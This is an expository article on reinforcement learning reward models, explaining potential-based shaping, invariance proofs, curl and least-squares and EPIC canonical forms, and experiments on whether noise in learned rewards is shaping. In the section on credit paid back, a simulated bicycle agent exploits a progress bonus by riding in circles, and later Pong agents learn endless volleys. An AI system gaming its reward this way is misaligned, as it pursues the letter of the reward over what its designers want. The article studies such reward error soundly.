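# Noise in Learned Reward Models: Harmless Shaping or Real Error, and What Potential-Shaping Analysis Can Show

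## Learned rewards, potential shaping and the question

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as possible. For an arcade game, the designer can use the score as the reward. Nobody knows how to write down a good reward for cleaning a table or driving considerately, so researchers fit a reward function to human demonstrations or judgements instead. This learned reward stands in for the true reward, the function the designer wants optimised. Plots of learned rewards often look noisy, with values that jump between neighbouring situations for no visible reason. Some of this noise may be harmless, because two reward functions with very different values can make exactly the same behaviour best. The rest is a real difference from the true reward and may cause an agent to learn the wrong task.

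### Decision processes and a gridworld

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward function R assigns a number to each transition, which is a single step from state s to state s′ by action a. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

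*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) gives a small example, a 10 by 10 grid where the true reward is 1 on a goal square in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. An agent that can stay put or step to a neighbouring square has 460 possible transitions, few enough to plot them all. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every step ending on the goal square earns the 1. From five steps away, the direct route earns nothing for four steps and then 1 on every step after that, a return of about 6.6. A detour of two extra steps lowers the return to about 5.3. The optimal policy is to take a shortest route to the goal square and stay on it.

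### Two ways to learn a reward

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) starts from recordings of an expert performing the task. In the version presented in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), the agent produces its own runs with a policy π, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's. The discriminator's output has the fixed form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), so its training can change only the score f, which ends up high for moves the expert makes often. The agent then trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s), and its runs come to resemble the expert's. The two steps alternate, with the discriminator training on the agent's new runs each time. Fu and colleagues also split f into g, meant to hold the reward, and γh(s′) − h(s), meant to absorb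 shaping. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) presents AIRL with the same update rule.

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP) learns a reward function from comparisons and needs no demonstrations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network assigns a reward to every step. The model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)), where S₁ and S₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the current learned reward and produces new clips to compare. A program can replace the human labeller by picking whichever clip has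 more true reward. Experiments on reward error rely on these synthetic labels because the true reward is then known and can be compared with the learned one.

### Credit that is paid back

Designers often add a bonus for progress so that the agent does not have to find the goal by chance. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 agent on a simulated bicycle whose trainers rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a row of stops where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every forward move, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent can gain 1 each time it repeats the pair. If each backward move also subtracts 3, the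 pair totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

Potential shaping is the general form of that repair. It replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ is any function of the state, set to zero in states where the task ends. The agent gets credit on reaching a state of higher potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this, and a converse too: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change is safe unless one assumes more about the decision process.

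Shaping can drastically change how a reward looks on a plot. Jenner and Gleave shaped their gridworld reward with the distance to the goal, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. If Φ is minus that distance and γ is again 0.9, standing still in the far corner, 18 steps from the goal, earns 1.8 per step. The first step towards the goal earns 2.7, more than the 2.0 for stepping onto the goal. An agent that stands in the corner for ever collects a discounted total of 18, while an agent that walks to the goal collects the same 18 from shaping plus the true reward. Walking to the goal is therefore still better, even though the plot seems to favour the far end of the grid. Jenner and Gleave also tried a random potential. The resulting plot looks like static, but the optimal policies are still those of the original goal reward.

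### Why noise might be shaping

If shaping with a random potential can make a clean reward look like noise, a noisy learned reward might be no worse than the true reward plus shaping from an arbitrary potential. Reward learning methods do not rule this out. Fu and colleagues point out that demonstrations from an optimal agent cannot in general distinguish a reward from its potential-shaped versions, so the data provide no basis for selecting the unshaped one. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that several reward functions can fit a data source equally well, however much data there is.

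Fu and colleagues found a shaped learned reward in a small experiment. They ran AIRL on random decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken from one particular state. When they let the learned reward depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they let it depend on both state and action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the advantage function, which measures how much return an action loses compared with the best available action. Plotted, this learned reward looks nothing like the true reward, but the two have the same optimal policies in the environment where it was learned.

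In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks, using either the true reward or one learned from comparisons. With 700 labels, agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better, "perhaps because the learned reward function is slightly better shaped". The team suggested that reward learning gives positive reward to any behaviour that high reward usually follows, so the agent is rewarded sooner. Two results with human labels are consistent with this. On a four-legged robot task, feedback from people asked to favour an upright posture was more useful than the synthetic labels. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score.

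The "perhaps" is in the original, and higher scores are only indirect evidence about the form of a reward. "Better shaped" may also mean only "more informative early on", which is a looser property than the formula above. For instance, a bonus for standing upright is not necessarily a difference of potentials. In the same paper, when Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one, and agents in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to endless volleys. That behavior would not be optimal under any potential shaping of the true reward.

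Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) give a firmer version of the hopeful reading in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They start from the idea that people judge a clip more by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones than by the reward collected in it. If so, DRLHP actually fits the optimal advantage function. Used as a reward, that function is equivalent to the true reward after potential shaping with Φ(s) set to the best expected return from s, so it has the same optimal policies and is unusually easy to learn from. This could explain the Enduro result, but not the robotics result with 1,400 labels, where a program compared clips by their true reward. The equivalence also holds only for the exact advantage function, in which the best action in every state scores zero. If an approximation misses that zero, the damage depends on the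 loops in the environment. An agent can gain reward by repeating a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero, as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

### Four kinds of difference

The question is whether the noise in a given learned reward is potential shaping or a real difference from the true reward, and how much we can learn by removing the shaping. Jenner and Gleave raised it after they tried to simplify learned rewards using only shaping and found that noise remained. Besides shaping and systematic error, there are two other common cases. A researcher who rules out shaping but overlooks them would blame the learning method for noise it did not cause.

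In the simplest case, exact shaping, the learned reward equals the true reward, perhaps times a positive constant, plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The two rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics and from any starting state. Training can still go better or worse because, as Jenner and Gleave caution, shaping may make the optimal policy easier or harder to find.

Some differences between rewards are harmless only while the dynamics stay the same. Skalse and colleagues define one family of these, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a step on a slippery floor ends on square A half the time and on square B the other half. Rewards of 1 and 1 then have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so every policy has the same expected return under both. If the floor dries and the step reaches A nine times in ten,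 the averages become 1 and 1.8. S′-redistribution also allows any value on transitions that cannot happen, and a plot that includes those transitions will look noisy even though their values don't affect expected return.

Shaping itself can become a difference of this kind. A reward function that depends only on the state and action has to assign the next state's potential to the action that led there under the original dynamics. If the dynamics change, the shaping terms no longer cancel. This happened to the 16-state reward when Fu and colleagues changed the transition probabilities. A new policy trained on that reward did only marginally better than random, while the state-only reward still gave optimal performance.

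Random error changes when one relearns the reward with new data samples or random seeds. Its sources include careless labels, too few comparisons and a network's random initial weights. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on different resamples of the same comparisons, and random error may be present where such networks' predictions disagree. But two runs may also learn different potentials, and that part of their disagreement is harmless. One therefore has to compare residuals, the differences that remain after removing the best-fitting shaping.

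Systematic error recurs when one relearns the reward in the same way. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a likely example, in which a reward model was trained on images of a gridworld with a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal. The model learned the rule "0 if a goal block is visible, otherwise 1". In the training images, the goal is hidden exactly when the agent stands on it, so both rules fit perfectly, and more images of the same kind would not favor the correct one.

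The cause of an error is separate from the harm it does. Michaud and colleagues tested their mistaken learned reward in a grid with two goal blocks, where its output for reaching a goal fell from about 1 to about 0. Agents trained on it still earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, because its output away from the goals had become slightly negative and reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues then imagine adding an object that deletes every goal block when touched. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn nothing, so the same error would be harmful there.

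How noisy a learned reward looks also doesn't show how much harm it does. The same researchers took reward models that had learned from Atari games with the score on screen, and removed the score. In Seaquest the output became far noisier, and the policy trained on it scored 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. In Breakout the output stayed clean and correct, but the policy scored 90, against 259. These are only two games, and training was imperfect with both the learned and true rewards, so the gaps don't measure reward error alone, but the cleaner reward had the larger relative shortfall. A more direct measure of harm is regret, the true return lost by following the policy that is best under the learned reward. A learned reward that is exactly a thousand times the true reward has zero regret, while a tiny error that swaps the best state with the second best can change what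 the agent does.

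## How shaping is recognised and removed

Potential shaping can change every value in a reward function, but it preserves the difference in return between any two routes that start and end in the same place and take the same number of steps. Researchers can therefore test whether two reward functions differ only by shaping, and remove the shaping, without training an agent.

### Five states and three routes

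An agent starts in state A and chooses whether to go to B, C or E. All three lead to D, where the agent stays forever. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for the step from B to D, 0.3 for the step from E to D and 0 for every other step.

Shaping this reward with the potential Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 5, Φ(C) = −3, Φ(E) = 1 and Φ(D) = 0 adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 to the reward for the step from A to B. The other steps follow the same rule.

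| Step | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A→C | 0 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| A→E | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| B→D | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| C→D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E→D | 0.3 | −1 | −0.7 |
| D→D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shaping lowers the return of every route by 2, so B is still the best choice and C the worst, even though the shaped rewards for single steps seem to describe another task. The highest shaped reward is on C→D, which has a true reward of 0, and B→D, the best step under the true reward, now has a reward of −4. Under the true reward, the routes through B, C and E return 0.9, 0 and 0.27, respectively. Under the shaped reward, they return 2.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.1, −4.7 + 0.9 × 3 = −2.0 and −1.1 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −1.73.

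### Why all the returns move together

The 2 is the potential of A, and a short calculation shows why nothing else matters. Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the shaping terms add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)], for t from 0 to T − 1.

The potential of s₁ appears in this sum twice. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens at every state between the first and the last, and what remains is

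γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This is a telescoping sum. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares it with a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its start and end points. The paper treats shaping as the gradient of the potential, with a discount factor added, and also uses the terms curl and divergence from vector calculus.

If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, and shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). In a task that ends, setting the potential to zero in the final states has the same effect. A policy doesn't affect its starting state, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states (or raises it, if that average is negative). Shaping therefore preserves the entire ranking of policies, not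 just the best policy.

The potential has to be bounded, although this matters only when there are infinitely many states. For example, an agent on an endless number line starts at zero and can only walk away from it. It earns 1 for every step to the right and 0 for every step to the left. The two routes never meet again, so some potential reproduces these rewards exactly. With γ = 0.9, that potential is 0 at the start and on the left, and about 1.1, 2.3, 3.7 and so on to the right. Yet walking right is better, because the potential grows so fast that its discounted value does not shrink to zero as the agent keeps walking. Jenner and colleagues use a similar graph to make this point.

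Adding the same constant c to every reward is also shaping, because a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state produces it. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each step. So a learned reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere has no real error in a task that runs forever. In a task that ends, the final state must have potential zero, which rules out this potential. A constant bonus per step would then reward the agent for taking longer.

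### Is anything else always harmless?

Detecting potential shaping is useful because no other kind of added term is as safe when the dynamics are unknown. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in their converse theorem, and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) restates it in a strong form. For any added term that is not potential shaping, there is some reward and some dynamics for which no policy is optimal under both the old and new rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell also traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based.

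The proof allows for any dynamics, including worlds in which an action can take the agent from any state to any other. The designer of a gridworld knows that the agent may slip, or that there may be a wall in an unknown place, but that the agent will not jump from one corner to the opposite one. An added term might do harm only in worlds with such jumps, and the 1999 theorem does not establish whether it would be safe in an ordinary grid.

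Jenner and colleagues settled this for many cases. They use a transition graph, which lists every step that might be possible, and any step not listed is known to be impossible. If the graph has what they call distinguishing actions, potential shaping is still the only added term that preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics that fit the graph. A graph has distinguishing actions if, whenever a state could lead to two different next states, there are two different actions, one able to lead to each. In the example, A could lead to B or C, so one action must be able to reach B and another must be able to reach C.

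The proof shows why the actions matter. Suppose an added term F never changes the optimal policies. Every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward. For any two endless paths from the same state, distinguishing actions guarantee that the agent can follow either path with certainty under some dynamics on the list. Both choices are optimal, so F has the same return along both paths. Because this holds for every such pair, F must be shaping, and its potential at any state is minus the return of F from that state. In the example, the shaping terms from B onwards return −5, so Φ(B) = 5. Every route from A returns −2, so Φ(A) = 2.

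If the condition fails, other additions can be safe. Suppose A had a single action that led to B, C or E by chance. The agent would have no decision to make, so adding 10 to the step from B to D would be harmless, although no bounded potential produces that change.

Someone who knows the dynamics exactly, and is sure they will not change, can ignore other differences between rewards besides shaping. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites the result that, in this case, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, a positive scale factor and S′-redistribution, which moves reward among an action's possible outcomes. A method that removes only shaping will therefore leave some differences that are harmless under the current dynamics.

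### Curl

Two routes with the same ends and the same length gain the same amount from shaping, so a change in the gap between their returns reveals something other than shaping. The shortest useful routes have two steps. Jenner and colleagues call a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end a diamond. If the paths run from s to t, one through x and the other through y, the curl of the reward on that diamond is

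[R(s→x) + γR(x→t)] − [R(s→y) + γR(y→t)].

We can test a learned reward against a reference by subtracting one from the other and computing the curl of the difference on every diamond. If the difference is pure shaping, every curl is zero, because shaping adds γ²Φ(t) − Φ(s) to the discounted return of both paths from s to t. In the example, the difference between the shaped and the true reward is the column of shaping terms. Their discounted sums are 2.5 − 4.5 = −2 through B, −4.7 + 2.7 = −2 through C and −1.1 − 0.9 = −2 through E, so all three curls are zero.

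One can also compute the curl of each reward separately. Under both rewards, the gap between the routes through B and C is 0.9, between B and E it is 0.63, and between E and C it is 0.27. This method works better when the rewards differ in scale. If the learned reward were twice the true reward plus shaping, its curls would be 1.8, 1.26 and 0.54. Each would be the true curl multiplied by the same scale factor, 2.

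Zero curl does not always prove that a difference is pure shaping. If B, C and E each led to a separate dead end, no two routes from A would ever meet, so there would be no curl to measure and any difference would pass the test. The proof needs what Jenner and colleagues call a diamond-complete graph, in which any two steps from the same state can each be followed by one more step that brings them to a common state. Diamonds can then fill the space between any two endless paths from the same state. Their discounted curls add up to the gap between the two paths' returns, apart from a remainder that discounting shrinks to zero. If all the curls are zero, the returns are equal, and the difference must be pure shaping.

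The example satisfies this condition because every route from A meets at D. The 10 by 10 gridworld described earlier also satisfies it, because the agent can always undo a move or stay put, so any two steps from a square can meet again on that square. This remains true with walls, as long as they block movement in both directions. Tasks with irreversible choices, such as breaking one of two objects, are more likely to violate the condition.

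Curl requires no fitting or choice of weights, and a non-zero value shows a particular place where the two rewards disagree. But curl does not show which of the four steps is wrong, and it does not produce a cleaned reward to plot.

### The least-squares split

To obtain a cleaned reward, one can look for the potential whose shaping terms come closest to the reward and subtract them. The usual measure of closeness is the sum of squared differences. For each step, let w be a positive weight that says how much that step counts. The task is to choose Φ to minimise

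Σ w [R(s, a, s′) − (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))]²,

where the sum runs over all possible steps. The expression in square brackets is the cleaned reward, R′. At the minimum, a small change in the potential of any single state makes no difference to the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to Φ(s) to zero gives a condition on R′ at that state:

(weighted total of R′ on steps out of s) − γ × (weighted total of R′ on steps into s) = 0.

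The left side is the divergence of R′ in Jenner and colleagues' paper, up to a positive factor for each state. They describe divergence as the outgoing flow of reward minus the discounted incoming flow. A reward is divergence-free if its divergence is zero at every state.

Their main result here is that every reward on a finite graph splits into a shaping part and a divergence-free part in exactly one way. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that the weighted sum of their step-by-step products is zero, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the original reward. Every class of shaping-equivalent rewards (with the scale held fixed) contains exactly one divergence-free member, which can therefore serve as the canonical form. It also has the smallest sum of squares in its class.

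To remove shaping, one computes the divergence of the original reward, solves a system of linear equations for the potential (one equation per state) and subtracts the resulting shaping terms. With all weights equal to 1, the true reward in the example has divergence 1 at B, 0.3 at E, −1.17 at D and 0 at A and C. After the subtraction, the steps from A to B, C and E have rewards of 0.28, −0.22 and −0.07, the steps from B, C and E to D have rewards of 0.25, −0.19 and −0.06, and the loop at D has a reward of 0. The shaped reward leads to the same seven numbers. Its sum of squares falls from 55.04 to 0.24, while that of the true reward falls from 1.09 to 0.24.

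The size of the shaping part measures how far a reward is from the smallest member of its class, not whether the reward is correct. In the example, shaping accounts for 99.6% of the shaped reward's squared size, but it also accounts for 78% of the true reward's. A large shaping share is therefore not evidence that most of a reward is harmless, though it is commonly misread that way. To judge a learned reward, one has to split its difference from a reference reward and examine the residual, which is what remains after the shaping part is removed. Because the split is linear, subtracting one cleaned reward from the other gives the same residual, which is zero in the example.

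The cleaned reward is not necessarily easier to read, and a person looking at a plot may well prefer the original. The true reward had two non-zero values, while its divergence-free form has six. Least squares favours many small values over a few large ones, so it tends to spread a single reward across several steps.

The choice of weights does not affect whether a difference counts as pure shaping. If it is not pure shaping, the weights affect how it is split between shaping and residual, and how large the residual appears. In a continuous environment, even weighting all steps equally involves a choice, because "equal weight" depends on how the states are described. For example, equal weight per metre is different from equal weight per unit of log distance.

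### The EPIC canonical form

Solving one equation per state is impractical when the states are camera images. Gleave and colleagues avoid the equations by using averages. Their formula belongs to EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure of distance between rewards that comes with a bound on regret. For a step from s to s′ by action a, the canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

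Here s and s′ are the fixed start and end states of the step. S and S′ are states drawn independently from a distribution the researcher picks, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. The formula takes the reward of the step, adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts γ times the overall average reward.

To see why shaping disappears, put γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into the formula and write m for the average potential of a random state. The four terms become:

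- the step itself: γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
- leaving s′: γ²m − γΦ(s′)
- leaving s: Φ(s) − γm
- the overall average: γm − γ²m

The shaping terms add up to zero for any potential. A high potential at s lowers the reward of the step and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so its effect cancels when the formula subtracts one from the other.

In the example, suppose the random states are uniform over A, B, C, D and E. The formula needs a reward for all 25 ordered pairs of states, including jumps the agent can never make, such as C→B. Let the true reward be 0 for these impossible jumps. For A→B, the formula then gives 0 + 0.18 − 0 − 0.05 = 0.13. If the shaping also extends to all 25 pairs, applying the formula to the shaped reward gives the same value, 2.5 − 3.51 + 1.1 + 0.04 = 0.13.

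However, only 7 of the 25 pairs are possible steps. Suppose the shaped reward matches the table on those 7 and is 0 on the other 18. It is still pure shaping of the true reward on the possible steps, but its canonical value for A→B is now 2.62. For A→C, the canonical values are −0.05 for the true reward and −3.32 for the shaped one. Jenner and colleagues criticise EPIC because values on impossible steps can make two equivalent rewards look far apart. The risk is considerable with learned rewards, because a neural network outputs a number for any pair of states but has had no training data on impossible steps.

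Gleave and colleagues deliberately include steps that are impossible in training, because such steps may become possible after deployment and a comparison that omits them could miss a serious error. This makes sense for someone who expects the dynamics to change and has reason to trust the reward's values on unseen steps. The least-squares split is safer for checking whether the noise in a plot of real steps is shaping, because it uses only the steps in the transition graph.

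Because the formula uses averages, an error in one reward value can also change the correction applied to other steps. Gleave and colleagues calculate how large this change can be. With five equally likely states and a reward that ignores the action, an error of 1 on a single step between two different states can change the correction by up to 0.236. Gleave and colleagues recommend a broad distribution over states and actions, which reduces this effect.

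A canonical form from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues uses the real dynamics instead. It takes the value function V (the expected return from each state) of any fixed policy and replaces the reward of each action with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the action's possible outcomes S′. This removes S′-redistribution along with shaping. If the fixed policy goes through C, the rewards in the example become 0.9 on A→B, 0.27 on A→E and 0 everywhere else, so the reward for each first step is how much better that step is than going through C. If the fixed policy is optimal, the rewards at A become 0 for B, −0.63 for E and −0.9 for C. This is the optimal advantage function, which Knox and colleagues suggest people's comparisons may teach. The drawback is that the method requires known dynamics and an accurate estimate of V.

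### Removing shaping from worst-case training

These methods are also useful in reward-robust reinforcement learning, where the designer accepts that the reward may be wrong and trains the agent for the worst case. An optimisation program called the adversary searches a set of rewards close to a given base reward for the one under which the current policy performs worst, and the agent then improves its policy under that reward. Researchers usually define "close" by differences in reward values, so the set contains many rewards that differ only by shaping. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) replaces each reward with one representative of its shaping class, so that the adversary no longer searches among rewards that differ only by shaping.

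Liu and colleagues explain the idea with a single choice between two actions that lead to the same next state. The two rewards, r₁ and r₂, can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the possible pairs fill a square. Shaping adds the same number to both rewards, and only their difference, r₁ − r₂, can affect the choice. Removing the shaping reduces the square to a line. When they measure closeness by squared distance, their representative is the least-squares one, found here by subtracting the average of the two rewards from each. This leaves (r₁ − r₂)/2 for the first action and −(r₁ − r₂)/2 for the second.

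Because the adversary estimates returns from a limited number of runs, estimation errors push it back and forth among equivalent rewards, even though in theory it gains nothing by moving in a shaping direction. In a small gridworld, Liu and colleagues found that a persistent and significant share of the ordinary adversary's updates went into shaping directions. With the shaping removed, that share was close to zero and the agent reached a substantially higher worst-case return.

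The replacement also provably leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, as long as the potential is set to zero at a common starting state. Otherwise, removing the shaping would shift the returns under each reward by a different constant, which would affect the adversary's comparison of returns across rewards. In the two-action case, an agent that always takes the first action earns at worst 0 under the original pairs and at worst −0.5 under the centred ones, unless later rewards make up the difference. In the neural-network version, an extra term in the training loss enforces the zero-potential condition.

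That version learns the potential from the agent's latest runs and subtracts the shaping before each policy update. It also replaces squared distance with a measure matched to the set of rewards under consideration, so the calculation is related to the least-squares split but not always identical to it. Liu and colleagues tested two such measures on eight tasks, including simulated walking robots, two Atari games and a robotic hand. Average returns were higher than with the ordinary robust method on every task, by 9% to 38% with one measure and 12% to 108% with the other.

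Any change to the reward can make training easier or harder, so higher returns alone would not show that removing shaping was the cause. Liu and colleagues provide more informative evidence from a two-legged walking task with perturbed rewards, where they put the removed shaping back a quarter at a time. The true return fell at each stage, from −188 with none restored to −260 with all of it restored. Subtracting the plain least-squares shaping gave −199, slightly worse than their own method, although the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. Adding shaping from a random potential gave −226, but the interval is so wide that it overlaps both the −188 and the −260 results. Removing shaping therefore seems to help on this task, but the advantage of their particular measure is less certain.

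All the rewards in the putback test are equivalent by the telescoping argument, to the extent that the learned potential is exact, so their different returns support Jenner and Gleave's caution about training on shaped rewards. Liu and colleagues deliberately perturbed the tasks' built-in rewards, so their results do not show how much of the noise in a reward learned from demonstrations or comparisons is shaping.

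## The experiments that raised the question

A designer who has fitted a reward to human judgements would like to find its mistakes before any agent acts on it. EPIC can't find them at that stage because it requires the true reward for comparison. The designer could train an agent and watch it, but training takes a lot of compute, and bad behaviour could come from either the reward or the training. Michaud and colleagues therefore inspected reward models directly, using tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. The tools were only partly helpful, and the team concluded that reward functions may require different tools from those used for policies.

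Jenner and Gleave presented their answer, which they call preprocessing, at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2021. Before plotting a learned reward, they search its shaping-equivalent versions for the simplest one and plot that instead. Both versions have the same optimal policies, so if a reader can tell from the simple plot which behaviour is best, that behaviour is also best under the original reward.

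### A search over potentials

The method requires two choices. One is an equivalence class, which fixes the rewards that count as interchangeable with the learned reward r. The other is a cost J, a number that should be low when a reward is easy to read. Jenner and Gleave chose potential shaping as the equivalence class, so the search runs over potentials:

minimise J(r′) over Φ, where r′ is r after shaping with Φ.

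They left out positive rescaling because their plots work at any scale. Including it would also have caused a problem, because shrinking every value towards zero lowers the objectives they minimize without making the reward any simpler.

When J is the average squared reward, this search is the least-squares split, and a system of linear equations gives the answer. For other costs, Jenner and Gleave use gradient descent. They start with some potential, then repeatedly compute r′ on a batch of transitions and adjust the potential slightly to lower the cost. The learned reward stays fixed, and the method needs only its output on each transition, so it works for any kind of reward model and any training method. An older approach fits a simple model to the learned reward and inspects that, but the simple model is usually not equivalent to the original.

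### Sparsity and smoothness

No formula captures everything that makes a reward readable. A reward with only a few non-zero values is easy to read, but so is one that takes one value in the left half of a room and another in the right half. Jenner and Gleave therefore suggest several costs, each describing a condition that is sufficient for readability but not necessary, and showing the user the best reward under each. They tested two:

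- sparsity: J = E[f(r(s, a, s′))]
- smoothness: J = E[f(rₜ − rₜ₊₁)], where rₜ and rₜ₊₁ are the rewards of two consecutive steps

E is the average over a coverage distribution, and f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|), which makes four cost functions. Counting the non-zero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but a count has no useful gradient for gradient descent, and a learned reward with a little noise everywhere usually has no exactly sparse equivalent.

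The logarithm changes which rewards the search favors. Under |x|, two rewards of 1 have the same total penalty as a single reward of 2. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 1.39 for the two rewards of 1 and 1.10 for the single 2, so the logarithmic version favors concentrating reward on fewer steps. It also favors abrupt changes over gradual ones. A rise from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1 under |x| whether it takes one step or four, but under the logarithm the penalty is 0.69 for the single jump and 0.89 for the four-step ramp. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither smoothness penalty, so these penalties leave the overall level of the reward undetermined.

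In the five-state example, the absolute values of the true reward add up to 1.3 and those of the shaped reward to 16.0. The equivalent reward with the smallest total, 0.9, assigns 0.63 to the step from A to B, −0.27 to the step from A to C, and 0 to every other step. The logarithmic version of the sparsity cost gives the same reward. This reward is easy to read because it shows that B is better than E and C is worse than E, but it is not the true reward, whose non-zero values are on the second steps. A search for the simplest equivalent recovers the true reward only if the true reward is close to the simplest in its class.

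### Rewards with known shaping

The first experiments used rewards that differed from a simple reward only by shaping. In the 10 by 10 gridworld, Jenner and Gleave could weight all 460 transitions equally in the cost function and plot every one. Each square of the plot has a circle for staying put and four triangles for moving away.

They made three shaped versions of the goal-square reward described earlier, which they call Goal, using three potentials: the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and a random potential. Simplification left Goal largely unchanged and turned all three shaped versions back into something close to it.

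A second reward, called Path, favours a particular diagonal route to the goal. It is a harder case for a sparsity cost, which does not inherently favour it because many of its values are non-zero. The search still recovered something similar to the original from each shaped version, apparently because the shaped versions had much higher costs. The choice among the four costs made very little difference. The absolute-value version of sparsity and the logarithmic version of smoothness worked slightly better than the alternatives, and on Path the logarithmic sparsity cost gave a somewhat less symmetric picture.

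These results show that the search works in a small world when a simple equivalent exists. With one potential value per square, the absolute-value costs are convex functions of the potential, so gradient descent reaches the lowest possible cost if it runs long enough, without getting stuck in a poor local minimum. The logarithmic costs have no such guarantee, so it is reassuring that the two kinds agreed.

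### Learned rewards in the same worlds

Jenner and Gleave then trained reward models on synthetic data from the same two tasks. They trained AIRL on runs from an expert policy and DRLHP on comparisons based on the true reward. Both methods learned a separate value for each transition, with no network to push neighbouring transitions towards similar values.

The DRLHP rewards still looked very noisy after simplification. The goal square tended to stand out somewhat more than before, but neither version was easy to understand. The AIRL rewards differed from the true reward even more, and shaping could not remove the difference.

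Gleave's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), reprints the same experiments with labels on the plots. Each method and task has four learned rewards, labelled "unshaped", "dense shaping", "negative shaping" and "random shaping". Neither publication explains whether the shaping was added to the reward that generated the training data or to the learned reward afterwards. For AIRL, shaping the reward that generated the data should make little difference, because the optimal policies stay the same and an optimal expert could therefore behave identically.

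Shaping could not remove the noise in these plots, so Jenner and Gleave suggest that DRLHP and AIRL learned "not just a complex but validly shaped version of the ground truth reward". They add that a larger equivalence class might remove more of the noise, but the simplified reward might then have different optimal policies under some dynamics.

The leftover noise is less surprising given that a potential on this grid has only 100 values, one per square, while the reward has 460. If every learned value had an independent random error of the same typical size, the best-fitting potential, in the least-squares sense, would remove on average only about 22% of the squared error. Jenner and Gleave minimised other objectives, so the figure is only a guide, but noise of this kind would mostly remain after any shaping.

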